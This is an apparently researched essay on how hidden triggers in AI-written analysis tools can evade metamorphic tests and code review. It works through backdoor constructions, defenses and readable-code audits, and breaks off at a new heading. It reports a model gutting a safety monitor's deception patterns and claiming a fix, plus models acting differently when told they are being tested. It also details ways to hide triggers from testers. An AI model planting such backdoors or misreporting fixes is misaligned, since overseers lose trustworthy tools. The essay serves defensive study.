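# Making AI-written analysis tools inspectable so that hidden conditional behavior can be found

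## Analysis tools, untrusted builders and what metamorphic tests miss

An analysis tool is a program that examines another system and reports something about it. In artificial intelligence research, that system is usually a trained model, which turns inputs into outputs through arithmetic on a great many numbers. People can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers one by one, so researchers write programs to analyze the model. Attribution tools, such as the widely used SHAP and LIME, score how much each feature of an input (an applicant's income, a wine's acidity) contributed to the model's output. Other tools examine what happens between input and output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a language model represents at its intermediate layers.

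Safety work relies on such tools more than it used to. One reason, given by Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. People who monitor a model by reading its text may therefore catch fewer problems, which makes tools that inspect the model's internals more urgent. Errors in those tools then matter more, and so does who wrote the tools.

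### Testing without a right answer

Testers usually run a program on an input whose correct output they already know. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge a test oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define an oracle as something that can verify a test's results, and the oracle problem as the situation where no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources.

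Attribution tools are especially hard to test. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) point out in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* that most measures of whether an attribution is faithful to the model require either the true attributions or artificial data with known relevant features, and that real applications have neither. The dataset can't show which attributions are correct, because the features that matter most in it may not be the ones a particular model uses. Several models can also predict about equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A surprising attribution score may therefore be an error in the tool or an accurate description of an unusual model.

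A small linear model makes the difficulty easier to see. It has one weight wᵢ for each feature i, multiplies each weight by the feature's input value xᵢ, and adds up the products. The right score for feature i is its contribution, wᵢ times xᵢ. With weights w = (3, 1, 2) and inputs x = (2, 1, 2), the model's output is 11 and the right scores are (6, 1, 4). The reader can work out these scores by hand and use them as an oracle to recognize wrong answers, which the tester of a larger tool with no oracle would have to find some other way.

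### When the builder is an AI

At AI companies, the builder of a tool is increasingly a model. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Anthropic's leadership put Claude's share of the company's code above 90 percent, counting scripts and experimental code, which is how many analysis tools start. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, though Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the productivity gain. Models also run whole experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents proposed and tested hypotheses on an open-ended safety research problem for 800 cumulative hours. They recovered 97% of the performance gap they were meant to close, compared with the 23% that two human researchers recovered in a week.

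Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that staff used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure." Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the tools used to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. The company did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, in which it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

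Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, still argues that the company's later models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, again rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Even so, the Risk Report lists eight routes to catastrophe, including deliberately undermining safety research and planting backdoors in code to benefit future misaligned models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, thezvi accepts several of its conclusions for present models but doubts that the company would notice trouble. An evaluation had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until a large review of old records.

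Experiments show what sabotage by a builder can look like. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) present case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code or mislabeled material while acting as autonomous agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested the propensity of four models to sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, a setting closer to the one at issue here.

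Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to conceal it, to test whether an audit would catch them. In one transcript, a model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The model edited the functions that load the monitor's patterns for deception and self-preservation so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. A human auditor working with an automated auditing agent distinguished the three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. The automated agent alone identified only one of the three.

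An empty list is a crude method, because anyone who feeds the repaired monitor one plainly deceptive message will see it pass without a flag. A more careful builder would leave the tool working and have it fail only in chosen cases. Such a tool has a trigger, which is the condition under which it departs from its normal behavior, and a payload, which is what it does when the trigger holds. Conditions in code do not by themselves prove that a tool has a trigger. The improved Jacobian lens, for example, has to contain rules for filtering out readings that its makers regard as spurious. A person could plant a trigger as easily as a model could. Users of an analysis tool want a reason to believe its answers that does not depend on the builder's good will, and tests are the obvious place to look for one.

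### Four relations on the linear model

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with one another, so it works without an oracle to supply the correct output. The method dates from a 1998 technical report, reissued online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which proposed building new test cases from tests a program had already passed. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but the sine of π − 1.234 must be the same number. If the program's two results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong and the program contains a fault. A rule like this, which links the outputs for two or more related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation.

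Four relations suggest themselves for a tool that scores the features of a linear model:

- Sum: the scores add up to the model's output. In the example, 6 + 1 + 4 = 11.
- Order: if the tester lists the features in a different order, the same scores come back in that order.
- Scaling: if the tester multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, every score grows or shrinks by that factor.
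- Zero weight: a feature whose weight is zero gets a score of zero.

A tester can check the sum and zero-weight rules with a single run of the tool, but in practice they belong with the other two because a tester can apply all four without knowing any nonzero score in advance.

A tool that multiplies weights by inputs satisfies all of them. So does a version with hidden conditional behavior. This version computes the right scores, then checks the weights for a trigger, which is a property that stays the same when the weights are reordered or multiplied by a positive number. The trigger could be, for example, that the largest weight, ignoring signs, is exactly three times the smallest nonzero weight. If the trigger holds, the payload swaps the two scores that are largest in absolute value, provided that both are nonzero and no third score ties with the smaller of them. Otherwise the tool returns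 the right scores unchanged.

With w = (3, 1, 2) the trigger holds, since 3 is three times 1, and the tool returns (4, 1, 6). A user who wants to know what drove the output learns that it was feature 3, with feature 1 some way behind. The truth is the reverse. Yet on triggered inputs the four relations find nothing:

| Relation | Test | Right scores | Dishonest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | w = (3, 1, 2), x = (2, 1, 2) | (6, 1, 4), total 11 | (4, 1, 6), total 11 |
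| Order | Feature 1 moves to the end: w = (1, 2, 3), x = (1, 2, 2) | (1, 4, 6) | (1, 6, 4) |
| Scaling | Weights ten times as large: w = (30, 10, 20) | (60, 10, 40) | (40, 10, 60) |
| Zero weight | A fourth feature with weight 0 and input 5 | (6, 1, 4, 0) | (4, 1, 6, 0) |

The same is true of every other input. If the trigger does not hold, the tool's scores are correct. If it does hold, the tool swaps two scores, which leaves their total unchanged, so the sum relation holds. Reordering the features changes neither the trigger nor which two scores are largest, so each feature keeps the same swapped score. (The clause about ties is needed because, if two scores tied for second place, the tool would have to pick one by its position in the list, and the order relation could expose that.) Multiplying the weights by a positive number also leaves the trigger unchanged and preserves the ranking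 of the scores, so the swapped scores scale in proportion. A feature with zero weight has a correct score of zero, and the payload moves only nonzero scores, so that score stays at zero.

This is the relation gap, where the tool's wrong answers satisfy every metamorphic relation that the testers tried. Testing more inputs does not help, because the tool passes even when every input is triggered. A wrong tool can also pass without a trigger or a clever swap. A program that divides the model's output equally among all features with nonzero weight, and so returns 11/3 three times in the example, satisfies the four relations on every input. Its output does not show which feature mattered.

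*Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) warns that a program may contain faults even if no metamorphic relation fails, and says that a good relation should detect wrong behavior as well as hold for correct behavior. It also describes a search algorithm by Ayerdi and colleagues that improves relations automatically by comparing them with a set of correct and incorrect runs of the program. This procedure is sensible for accidental faults but has two weaknesses against a hostile builder. Somebody has to know which runs are correct, which requires the oracle that metamorphic testing is meant to avoid, and the incorrect runs have to resemble a payload that nobody has seen yet.

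### A fifth relation, and the inputs it has to reach

A fifth relation, locality, can still expose the dishonest tool. In a linear model, a feature's score should depend only on its own weight and input. To test this, the tester changes something about one feature and checks that the other features' scores do not change.

In the same example, suppose the tester raises the weight of feature 2 from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the inputs unchanged. The largest weight is now twice the smallest, so the trigger no longer holds. The dishonest tool returns (4, 1, 6) before the change and (6, 1.5, 4) after it. Locality fails because the value for feature 1 changes from 4 to 6 even though the tester changed only the weight of feature 2.

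For the linear model, locality and the sum and zero-weight relations together leave only one possible set of scores. If every weight except that of feature 1 is set to zero, so that w = (3, 0, 0), the other features must score zero. The scores must add up to the output, which is now 6, so feature 1 must score 6. By locality, it must also score 6 when the other weights return to 1 and 2. The same reasoning works for any feature and any weights, so a tool that satisfies these three relations on all inputs returns wᵢ times xᵢ on all inputs.

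However, the testers have not tried all inputs. Suppose they change the weight of feature 2 from 1.5 to 1.2. The largest weight is 2 times the smallest in one run and 2.5 times in the other. The trigger holds in neither run, so the pair passes. A locality test can expose the swap only if the trigger holds in at least one run of the pair. The simplest case is when it holds in one run but not the other. If it holds in both, the test can still expose the swap if the change alters one of the two swapped scores. The coverage gap arises because the tool misbehaves only on inputs that no test tried.

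Testers of real attribution tools often cannot use locality. If a model multiplies two features together, the first feature's contribution depends on the value of the second, and a correct tool should reflect that. Spieker and colleagues give this kind of dependence as one reason why precise oracles for attribution are hard to define. Locality is false for such models, so a tester who required it to close the gap would reject good tools.

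### How many random tests a rare trigger takes

The coverage gap widens as the trigger becomes rarer. Let p be the probability that one randomly drawn test reaches the trigger and shows the fault. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault at least once, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is about 3/p tests, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

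For p = 1/1000, that means about 3,000 tests, which a computer can run in minutes. A tester who stops at 1,000, expecting that to be enough, misses the trigger 37 percent of the time. After 10,000 tests, the chance of a miss is below one in 20,000.

For p = 2⁻⁶⁴ the tester needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take about 1,750 years at a billion tests a second. A million tests would find the trigger with a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. Computers routinely handle 64-bit numbers, so a builder can make p this small with a condition that some 64-bit number, computed from the input and spread evenly over its range, equals one chosen value. Random testing can approach proof only where something else sets a lower limit on p, as the restrictions on certain kinds of program do.

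The probability p depends on both the trigger and how the tester draws inputs. In the example, the trigger holds when the largest weight is exactly three times the smallest. If the tester draws three weights at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10, this happens in 72 of the 1,000 equally likely combinations, and about 41 draws give a 95 percent chance of meeting the trigger at least once. If the tester runs the same code on random decimals with fifteen digits, an exact ratio of three will practically never come up.

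*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) discusses when to stop testing and explains the usual answer, an adequacy criterion, which is a set of requirements that test cases must meet for testing to count as thorough. The criterion also guides the choice of inputs. Accidental faults arise independently of the criterion, so meeting it is some evidence that they are absent. But a hostile builder who knows or can guess the criterion can pick a trigger that tests meeting it still miss.

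### When honest tools fail the tests too

The arithmetic is valid only if one failed relation is conclusive. That is true for the linear model but not for tools in actual use, as experiments by Spieker and colleagues show. They trained 85 models from six families on each of two standard datasets, California house prices and red wine quality. For each dataset they kept the models whose error was within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. They then tested SHAP and LIME on these models with five metamorphic relations of their own, most of which change a feature slightly and check whether the prediction moves as the tool's scores imply.

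Violations were common. One relation requires the two top-scoring features to move the prediction in the same proportion as their scores. SHAP violated it on 51% of the house inputs and 70% of the wine inputs, and LIME on 33% and 69%. Between 26% and 33% of the features that the tools rated irrelevant still affected the prediction or the explanation beyond the permitted tolerance. Both tools ranked features far better than random scores did, and the researchers caution that a violation does not necessarily mean the tool has failed, because features can interact and a low-scoring feature may still matter a little.

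A rare payload would be hard to see in these numbers. The swapped scores (4, 1, 6) break the proportionality relation, because features 3 and 1 have scores in the ratio 6 to 4, while equal nudges to them move the output in the ratio 2 to 3. But a trigger that holds on one input in a thousand would raise SHAP's violation rate on the house data from 51% to at most 51.1%, and no tester would notice the change. Another of the measures misses the swap altogether. It checks whether nudging the top-scoring feature moves the prediction more than nudging the bottom-scoring one. In the swapped answer those are feature 3, with weight 2, and feature 2, with weight 1, so the check passes.

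### Clocks and compilers

So far the tool's behavior has depended only on the weights and inputs that the tester supplies. The environment gap arises when a tool's behavior also depends on something outside its input, such as the clock, a file, or signs that a test is under way. Suppose the dishonest tool drops its condition on the weights and instead swaps the two largest scores whenever the computer's clock shows a date after 1 March 2027. A tester who works before that date will find that all five relations hold, even after running every possible input, because p is zero until then.

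A builder could make a tool's hidden behavior depend on signs of testing just as well as on a date, and there is some evidence that current models themselves respond to such signs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It tested a model's behavior rather than code that a model wrote, but a program can check for this kind of cue in a single line.

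The toolchain gap lies between the source code that people inspected and the program that runs. Suppose the tool's source consists of one instruction, to multiply each weight by its input. A compiler has to translate that source into machine instructions before a computer can execute it, and a compiler that someone has tampered with can add the swap during translation. Reviewers would rightly find no fault in the source, but users would still get (4, 1, 6).

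## Why having the source code is not enough to find a trigger

We assume for now that the compiler translates the source file faithfully. A user may be able to run an analysis tool, read its source, or inspect it. Running the tool means supplying inputs and collecting outputs, as a metamorphic tester does. Having the source also gives the user every instruction and stored number. To inspect the tool, the user must be able to work out from the source, in the time available, whether any input makes the tool misbehave.

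Having the source code is enough to find the trigger in the dishonest tool from the linear example. One readable line compares the largest weight with three times the smallest, and any reader can write down weights that satisfy it. But the builder could instead pass the weights and inputs through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data into a number of fixed length, and compare the result with a stored number. Readers could still see that the tool contains a condition, but they could not work out which inputs meet it, because nobody knows how to reverse a good hash function except by guessing. They would not learn which model the builder wanted to misreport unless they happened to guess it.

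### What queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) made these distinctions precise for trained models. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate but contains a backdoor, meaning a trigger and payload that the company can set off with a secret key. With the key, the company can flip the decision on any application by changing a few bits of it, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

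A backdoor in a classifier is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one that honest training would produce. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for algorithms that can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even for algorithms that receive the complete description of the classifier, including all its weights.

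The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The company adds this check to the classifier, which then treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the payload takes over. Random inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one, even after seeing many examples. The method works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

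A builder could put the same check into the linear tool, with the signature in the last digits of the inputs. The tool would swap the two largest scores whenever the signature was valid. The stored hash matches only inputs that the builder chose in advance, but with a signing key the builder could trigger the swap later for any model by slightly changing the inputs.

Reading the source code can expose this backdoor, but it does not make finding a trigger practical. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who reads the full description cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. But they do not try to hide the signature check, so a reader who finds one in a program that should only multiply weights by inputs can reject the program without knowing a trigger.

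### What full access cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that contain no such check. One targets a training method called random Fourier features, which draws many random numbers, uses them to turn each input into many cosine values, and then learns how much weight to give each cosine. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, on the right data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classifier's decision.

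To detect this backdoor, an algorithm would have to tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones. That is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar construction exists for small networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

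Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier lattice-based backdoor gives its owner less power than it seems to, since someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the same classifier. Their own backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, under some conditions on the later layers and the inputs. The trainer keeps a secret vector that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. When the compression is strong, the honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so unlimited computing power would barely help a detector tell them apart. Without the secret vector, finding such a pair of inputs, the original and the altered one, is infeasible under standard assumptions.

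A white-box backdoor is undetectable only relative to what an honest builder would have delivered. Here the backdoor goes undetected because an honest network also contains a large block of random numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box backdoors to any training method, as long as the resulting program is then scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models in that setting have to be scrambled too.

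A tool that trains its own small model, or comes with a large table of supposedly random numbers, can conceal a trigger from people reading its source code in a way that a ten-line analysis tool can't. Users can make this harder by supplying the random numbers themselves, one of the remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss.

How the trigger gets into the program also affects how hard it is to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only choose the labels on training examples. This attacker needs the model to learn the trigger condition through training, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together,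 but when it depended on a problem that is cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The builder of an analysis tool writes the condition directly into the code, so it can use one that is too hard to learn from examples.

All the impossibility results depend on unproved assumptions, and some cryptography has recently turned out to be weaker than expected. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the current US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had also reported a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of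 cryptographers, the company found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for relying on them. The random-feature backdoor relies on unstructured lattices. Users should not count on broken cryptography to expose a builder, who can in any case choose among signature schemes.

### A game with a random trigger

Users of an analysis tool may only need to know whether it misbehaves on their particular input, which is a narrower problem than judging the whole program. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game between an attacker and a defender.

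The game uses functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. For the linear tool, the bits could encode the weights and inputs, and the function could return 1 if the tool gives feature 1 the highest score. With w = (3, 1, 2) and x = (2, 1, 2), the honest tool's function returns 1 and the dishonest tool's returns 0. Both functions must belong to a known class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game then has four steps:

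1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger t from D.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses a dishonest function g from F. It must differ from f at the trigger, and a random input from D may expose a difference with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or g with the trigger t. The defender sees the function's full description and the input, can run the function on further random inputs, and must decide which of the two cases it is.

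Guessing wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The functions depend only on their inputs, so the game does not cover the environment gap. A tool that checks the clock fits the game only if the time counts as part of its input.

### When detection is possible in principle

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chance of success depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class F, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the rules that return 1 when a number is at least some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either output, but they can never return 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the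 larger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore approach certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F). Their proof also gives explicit bounds. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the functions disagree on at most one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5 percent of the time. If they may disagree on one in a thousand, some attacker can hold every defender to 50.05 percent, barely better than guessing.

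The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that the sample will usually miss every input where f and g disagree, then learns a new function from the results and uses it to predict the output on the suspect input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects if it differs from what the suspect function returned. A rarer trigger is harder to find with ordinary tests, but it makes this defense easier because the samples used for relearning are less likely to include inputs that activate it.

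The learner in this proof can take exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, and the whole defense becomes efficient. Many classes have no known efficient learning algorithm.

### Why no efficient scanner works on every program

Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and any program with a bounded running time can be converted into one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and behave identically.

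The attacker's honest function f is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker obfuscates f before handing it over. After the trigger t is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the same outputs everywhere except at t and gives no usable information about the correct output there. The dishonest function g uses this punctured key and a hard-coded wrong output for t, and the attacker obfuscates it too. The two functions differ only at t, which is one of 2ⁿ possible inputs.

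A third program, which uses the punctured key but has the right output for t written in, shows why the defender fails. It behaves exactly like f, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can tell it from f. It differs from g in only one stored bit, and the punctured key does not help the defender work out what that bit should be. An efficient defender therefore cannot tell f from g, and can win only negligibly more than half the time.

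This rules out an efficient scanner that can reliably tell, for any source code and any input, whether the input is a trigger. It does not make such code likely in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on this kind of obfuscation as far from practical, and a user can refuse a tool whose code nobody can follow. Information about how the builder worked can also help. For example, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could compute the correct output at t and see that the tool's output is wrong.

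### Counting the steps in a decision tree

Reading the program works well for a defender when the program is a small decision tree. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches left or right on the result, and ends at a leaf that holds the output. If the bits are independent coin tosses, each new bit tested halves the share of inputs still on the path. A random input therefore reaches a leaf at depth 40 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion, and random testing would need about 3.3 trillion runs for a 95 percent chance of reaching it. Someone who already has an input that leads to the leaf can work out how rarely it is reached by following the input's path and counting the 40 tests.

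Christiano and colleagues use this count to build a defense. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts an error rate of δ = 1 percent. The defender rejects an input if the leaf it reaches has a probability of at most δ/1,000, or one in 100,000, of being reached by a random input. Such leaves are at depth 17 or more. There are at most 1,000 of them, so false alarms occur on at most 1 percent of random inputs.

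The check also catches triggers. The trigger reaches depth a in the honest tree f and depth b in the dishonest tree g. The two paths together fix at most a + b bits, so at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs follow both. On all of these inputs, each tree returns the same output as it does on the trigger, so the two trees disagree. Since they can disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ cannot exceed ε. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, a + b must be at least 40. A randomly drawn trigger has a 99 percent chance of reaching depth 16 or less in the honest tree, in which case it must be at depth 24 or more in the dishonest tree, well past the cutoff.

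The defense takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. But it relies on the input bits being independent, because correlated bits could send ordinary inputs to a deep leaf. Also, most analysis tools are not small trees. A tree that multiplied and compared weights of even modest precision would need an enormous number of leaves.

### A formula in which every gate looks ordinary

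Christiano and colleagues call the depth count a mechanistic defense because it uses how the program computes its answer on the suspect input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats an obvious extension of this defense to logical formulas, which checks each gate and flags any combination of inputs the gate would rarely receive.

The honest formula returns 1 when the last two bits, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. Read's version, in which "∨" means "or" and writing two terms side by side means "and", is

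(…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁.

Read's formula can be understood as a running value that starts at x₁ and takes in one bit at a time. When xₙ is 1, each step replaces the running value with the current bit, so the final result is xₙ₋₁, as in the honest formula. When xₙ is 0, the running value stays at 1 only while every bit has been 1. The honest formula always returns 0 in that case, so the two formulas differ only when the input is all 1s followed by a single 0. For example, with four bits, the honest formula returns 0 on 1110 and Read's returns 1.

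On random inputs, every gate in Read's formula receives each of its four possible input patterns with probability at least 1/8. Half of all inputs have xₙ = 1, which keeps resetting the running value and so varies the gates' inputs. With 41 bits, the formula has 117 gates, and a hundred random tests have a better than 99.9 percent chance of giving every gate all four patterns. A tester who used that as the criterion for thoroughness would stop there. But the chance that those tests include the one bad input is about one in 22 billion.

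A program can therefore contain a very rare trigger even if no single step looks unusual. A reviewer who checks each line for odd conditions, or a monitor that flags rarely used code, could miss it. Simplifying this formula exposes the trigger. The result is x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁, whose long first term is true on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might rewrite formulas before examining them, but no known method quickly finds a revealing form of every formula.

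### When the builder picks the trigger

The positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the honest function. A hostile builder can instead choose the model it wants to misreport and write the tool around that model.

Without the rule, defense is impossible in general. Consider functions that return 1 on exactly one input, a class whose VC dimension is only 1. If the attacker can choose both functions after seeing t, the honest one can return 1 only at t and the dishonest one only at some other random input. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender almost always receives a function that returns 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated input on which it returns 0, and so can only guess. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is unrealistic for the problem that motivated them, an AI system that behaves well in training and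 badly when it detects that training is over.

The impossibility results still hold when the builder can choose the trigger, because the builder can choose it at random, as in the original game. But the relearning defense loses its guarantee, because a relearned function is accurate only on average. If it is wrong on one input in a thousand, the builder can look for a trigger among those inputs. Since only two outputs are possible, the relearned function gives the same wrong output on that trigger as the dishonest one, so the defender accepts.

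Christiano and colleagues think a variant might do better on real backdoors. It samples a single function from those close to the suspect one, favoring closer ones. A small change to the suspect function barely alters what this sampling returns, even at an input the attacker picked. But the sampled functions still have to be right at that input, and the proof again guarantees this only on average.

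The depth count is more reliable because the inequality a + b ≥ 40 applies to any trigger, including one that the builder chose. The random draw only kept the honest path short. If users know for some other reason that an honest tree would never go deeper than 16, a dishonest tree that differs on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs must go to depth 24 or more at every trigger. This is one reason to limit a program's form in advance. A builder could evade the count with a more common trigger, but random tests would then reach it more often, and whether they exposed it would depend on the relation gap.

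ARC proposes other versions of the game that would limit the attacker more realistically, for instance by capping its computing budget or letting the defender see a record of its computation. ARC is also still pursuing defenses that look at mechanisms, and in *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director plans to focus on finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behavior and using them to detect misalignment. Users who suspect a backdoor can also try to correct a tool's answers without finding the trigger.

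Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a defense against hidden triggers exists for circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, a class between small decision trees and unrestricted circuits. Depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, and in these circuits, doubling the number of inputs adds only a fixed number of layers. They can compute the same functions as logical formulas of polynomial size, which include Read's example. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn the whole class, so a defense would need some method other than relearning. A trigger can be hidden from a check on individual gates without obfuscating the formula, but a cleverer check might still find it. Even if a defense exists, it would protect users only against random triggers, unless it also worked, as the depth count can, for triggers that the builder picked.

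## Short readable code and review by independent people

The builders in the last section could deliver any program they liked, including one that nobody can follow. Users can instead ask for a short, plainly written tool, give it to people who had no part in building it, and reject it if those people cannot explain every line.

The argument for short code has three premises: a short program has fewer places to hide a trigger, people can read all of it, and a condition that the task does not call for stands out. In Python, the honest tool for the linear model needs one line of working code:

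`return [w_i * x_i for w_i, x_i in zip(w, x)]`

This line multiplies each weight by its matching input. The dishonest version also has to find the largest and smallest weights, compare them, pick out the two largest scores, rule out ties and make the swap. A reader who knows that the tool should only multiply will ask what the extra lines are for. Making the trigger rare does not hide it from that reader, because a condition that one input in 2⁶⁴ meets takes as much code as one that half of all inputs meet.

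Each premise has a weakness. A tool's length usually means the lines its builder wrote, but a ten-line tool that calls a numerical library also runs thousands of lines of library code. This matters less if many people used the library before the builder chose it, and more if the library is obscure. People can also read a line without seeing all its consequences. Read's formula, from the last section, is short and uses ordinary steps, but still has a very rare trigger. Finally, an odd condition stands out only if the program has few legitimate ones. In the improved Jacobian lens, a reviewer would have to judge whether each filtering rule belongs there.

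### A voting program in 460 lines

Some of the most direct evidence about such reviews comes from voting machines. A programmer who wants to rig an election has much the same problem as a hostile builder, because the machine has to count correctly when officials test it but miscount during the election.

In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented Pvote, a program that shows voters a ballot and records their choices. Its 460 lines, written in a restricted form of Python, handle touchscreens, synchronized sound and input devices for people with disabilities. The software in one commercial Diebold voting machine of the time had more than 50,000 lines.

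Pvote is so short because officials use other software to draw every screen and record every spoken message before the election. They put the images, the sounds and a description of which button leads where into one data file. On election day, Pvote only has to show the images, play the sounds, follow the description and record the selections.

Yee asks whether this design removes complexity or only moves it. Much of it moves, since somebody still has to lay out the ballot, and a data file that put one candidate's picture on another's button would mislead voters even if Pvote had no faults. But the data file is easier to check than a program that draws screens as it runs. It can specify only the few actions that Pvote allows, and officials can publish it before the election so that political parties and the public can try the ballot on their own copies of Pvote. Nobody then has to trust the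 software that drew the screens, because anyone can examine its output.

The designer of an analysis tool could move thresholds and filtering rules out of the code and into a published table. This helps reviewers if the table has a dozen entries and gives a reason for each, but not if it holds thousands of supposedly random numbers.

The 460 lines also leave out the Python interpreter, the graphics library and the operating system, all of which Pvote needs to run. A reviewer who reads only Pvote learns nothing about them.

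### Twenty hours on a hundred lines

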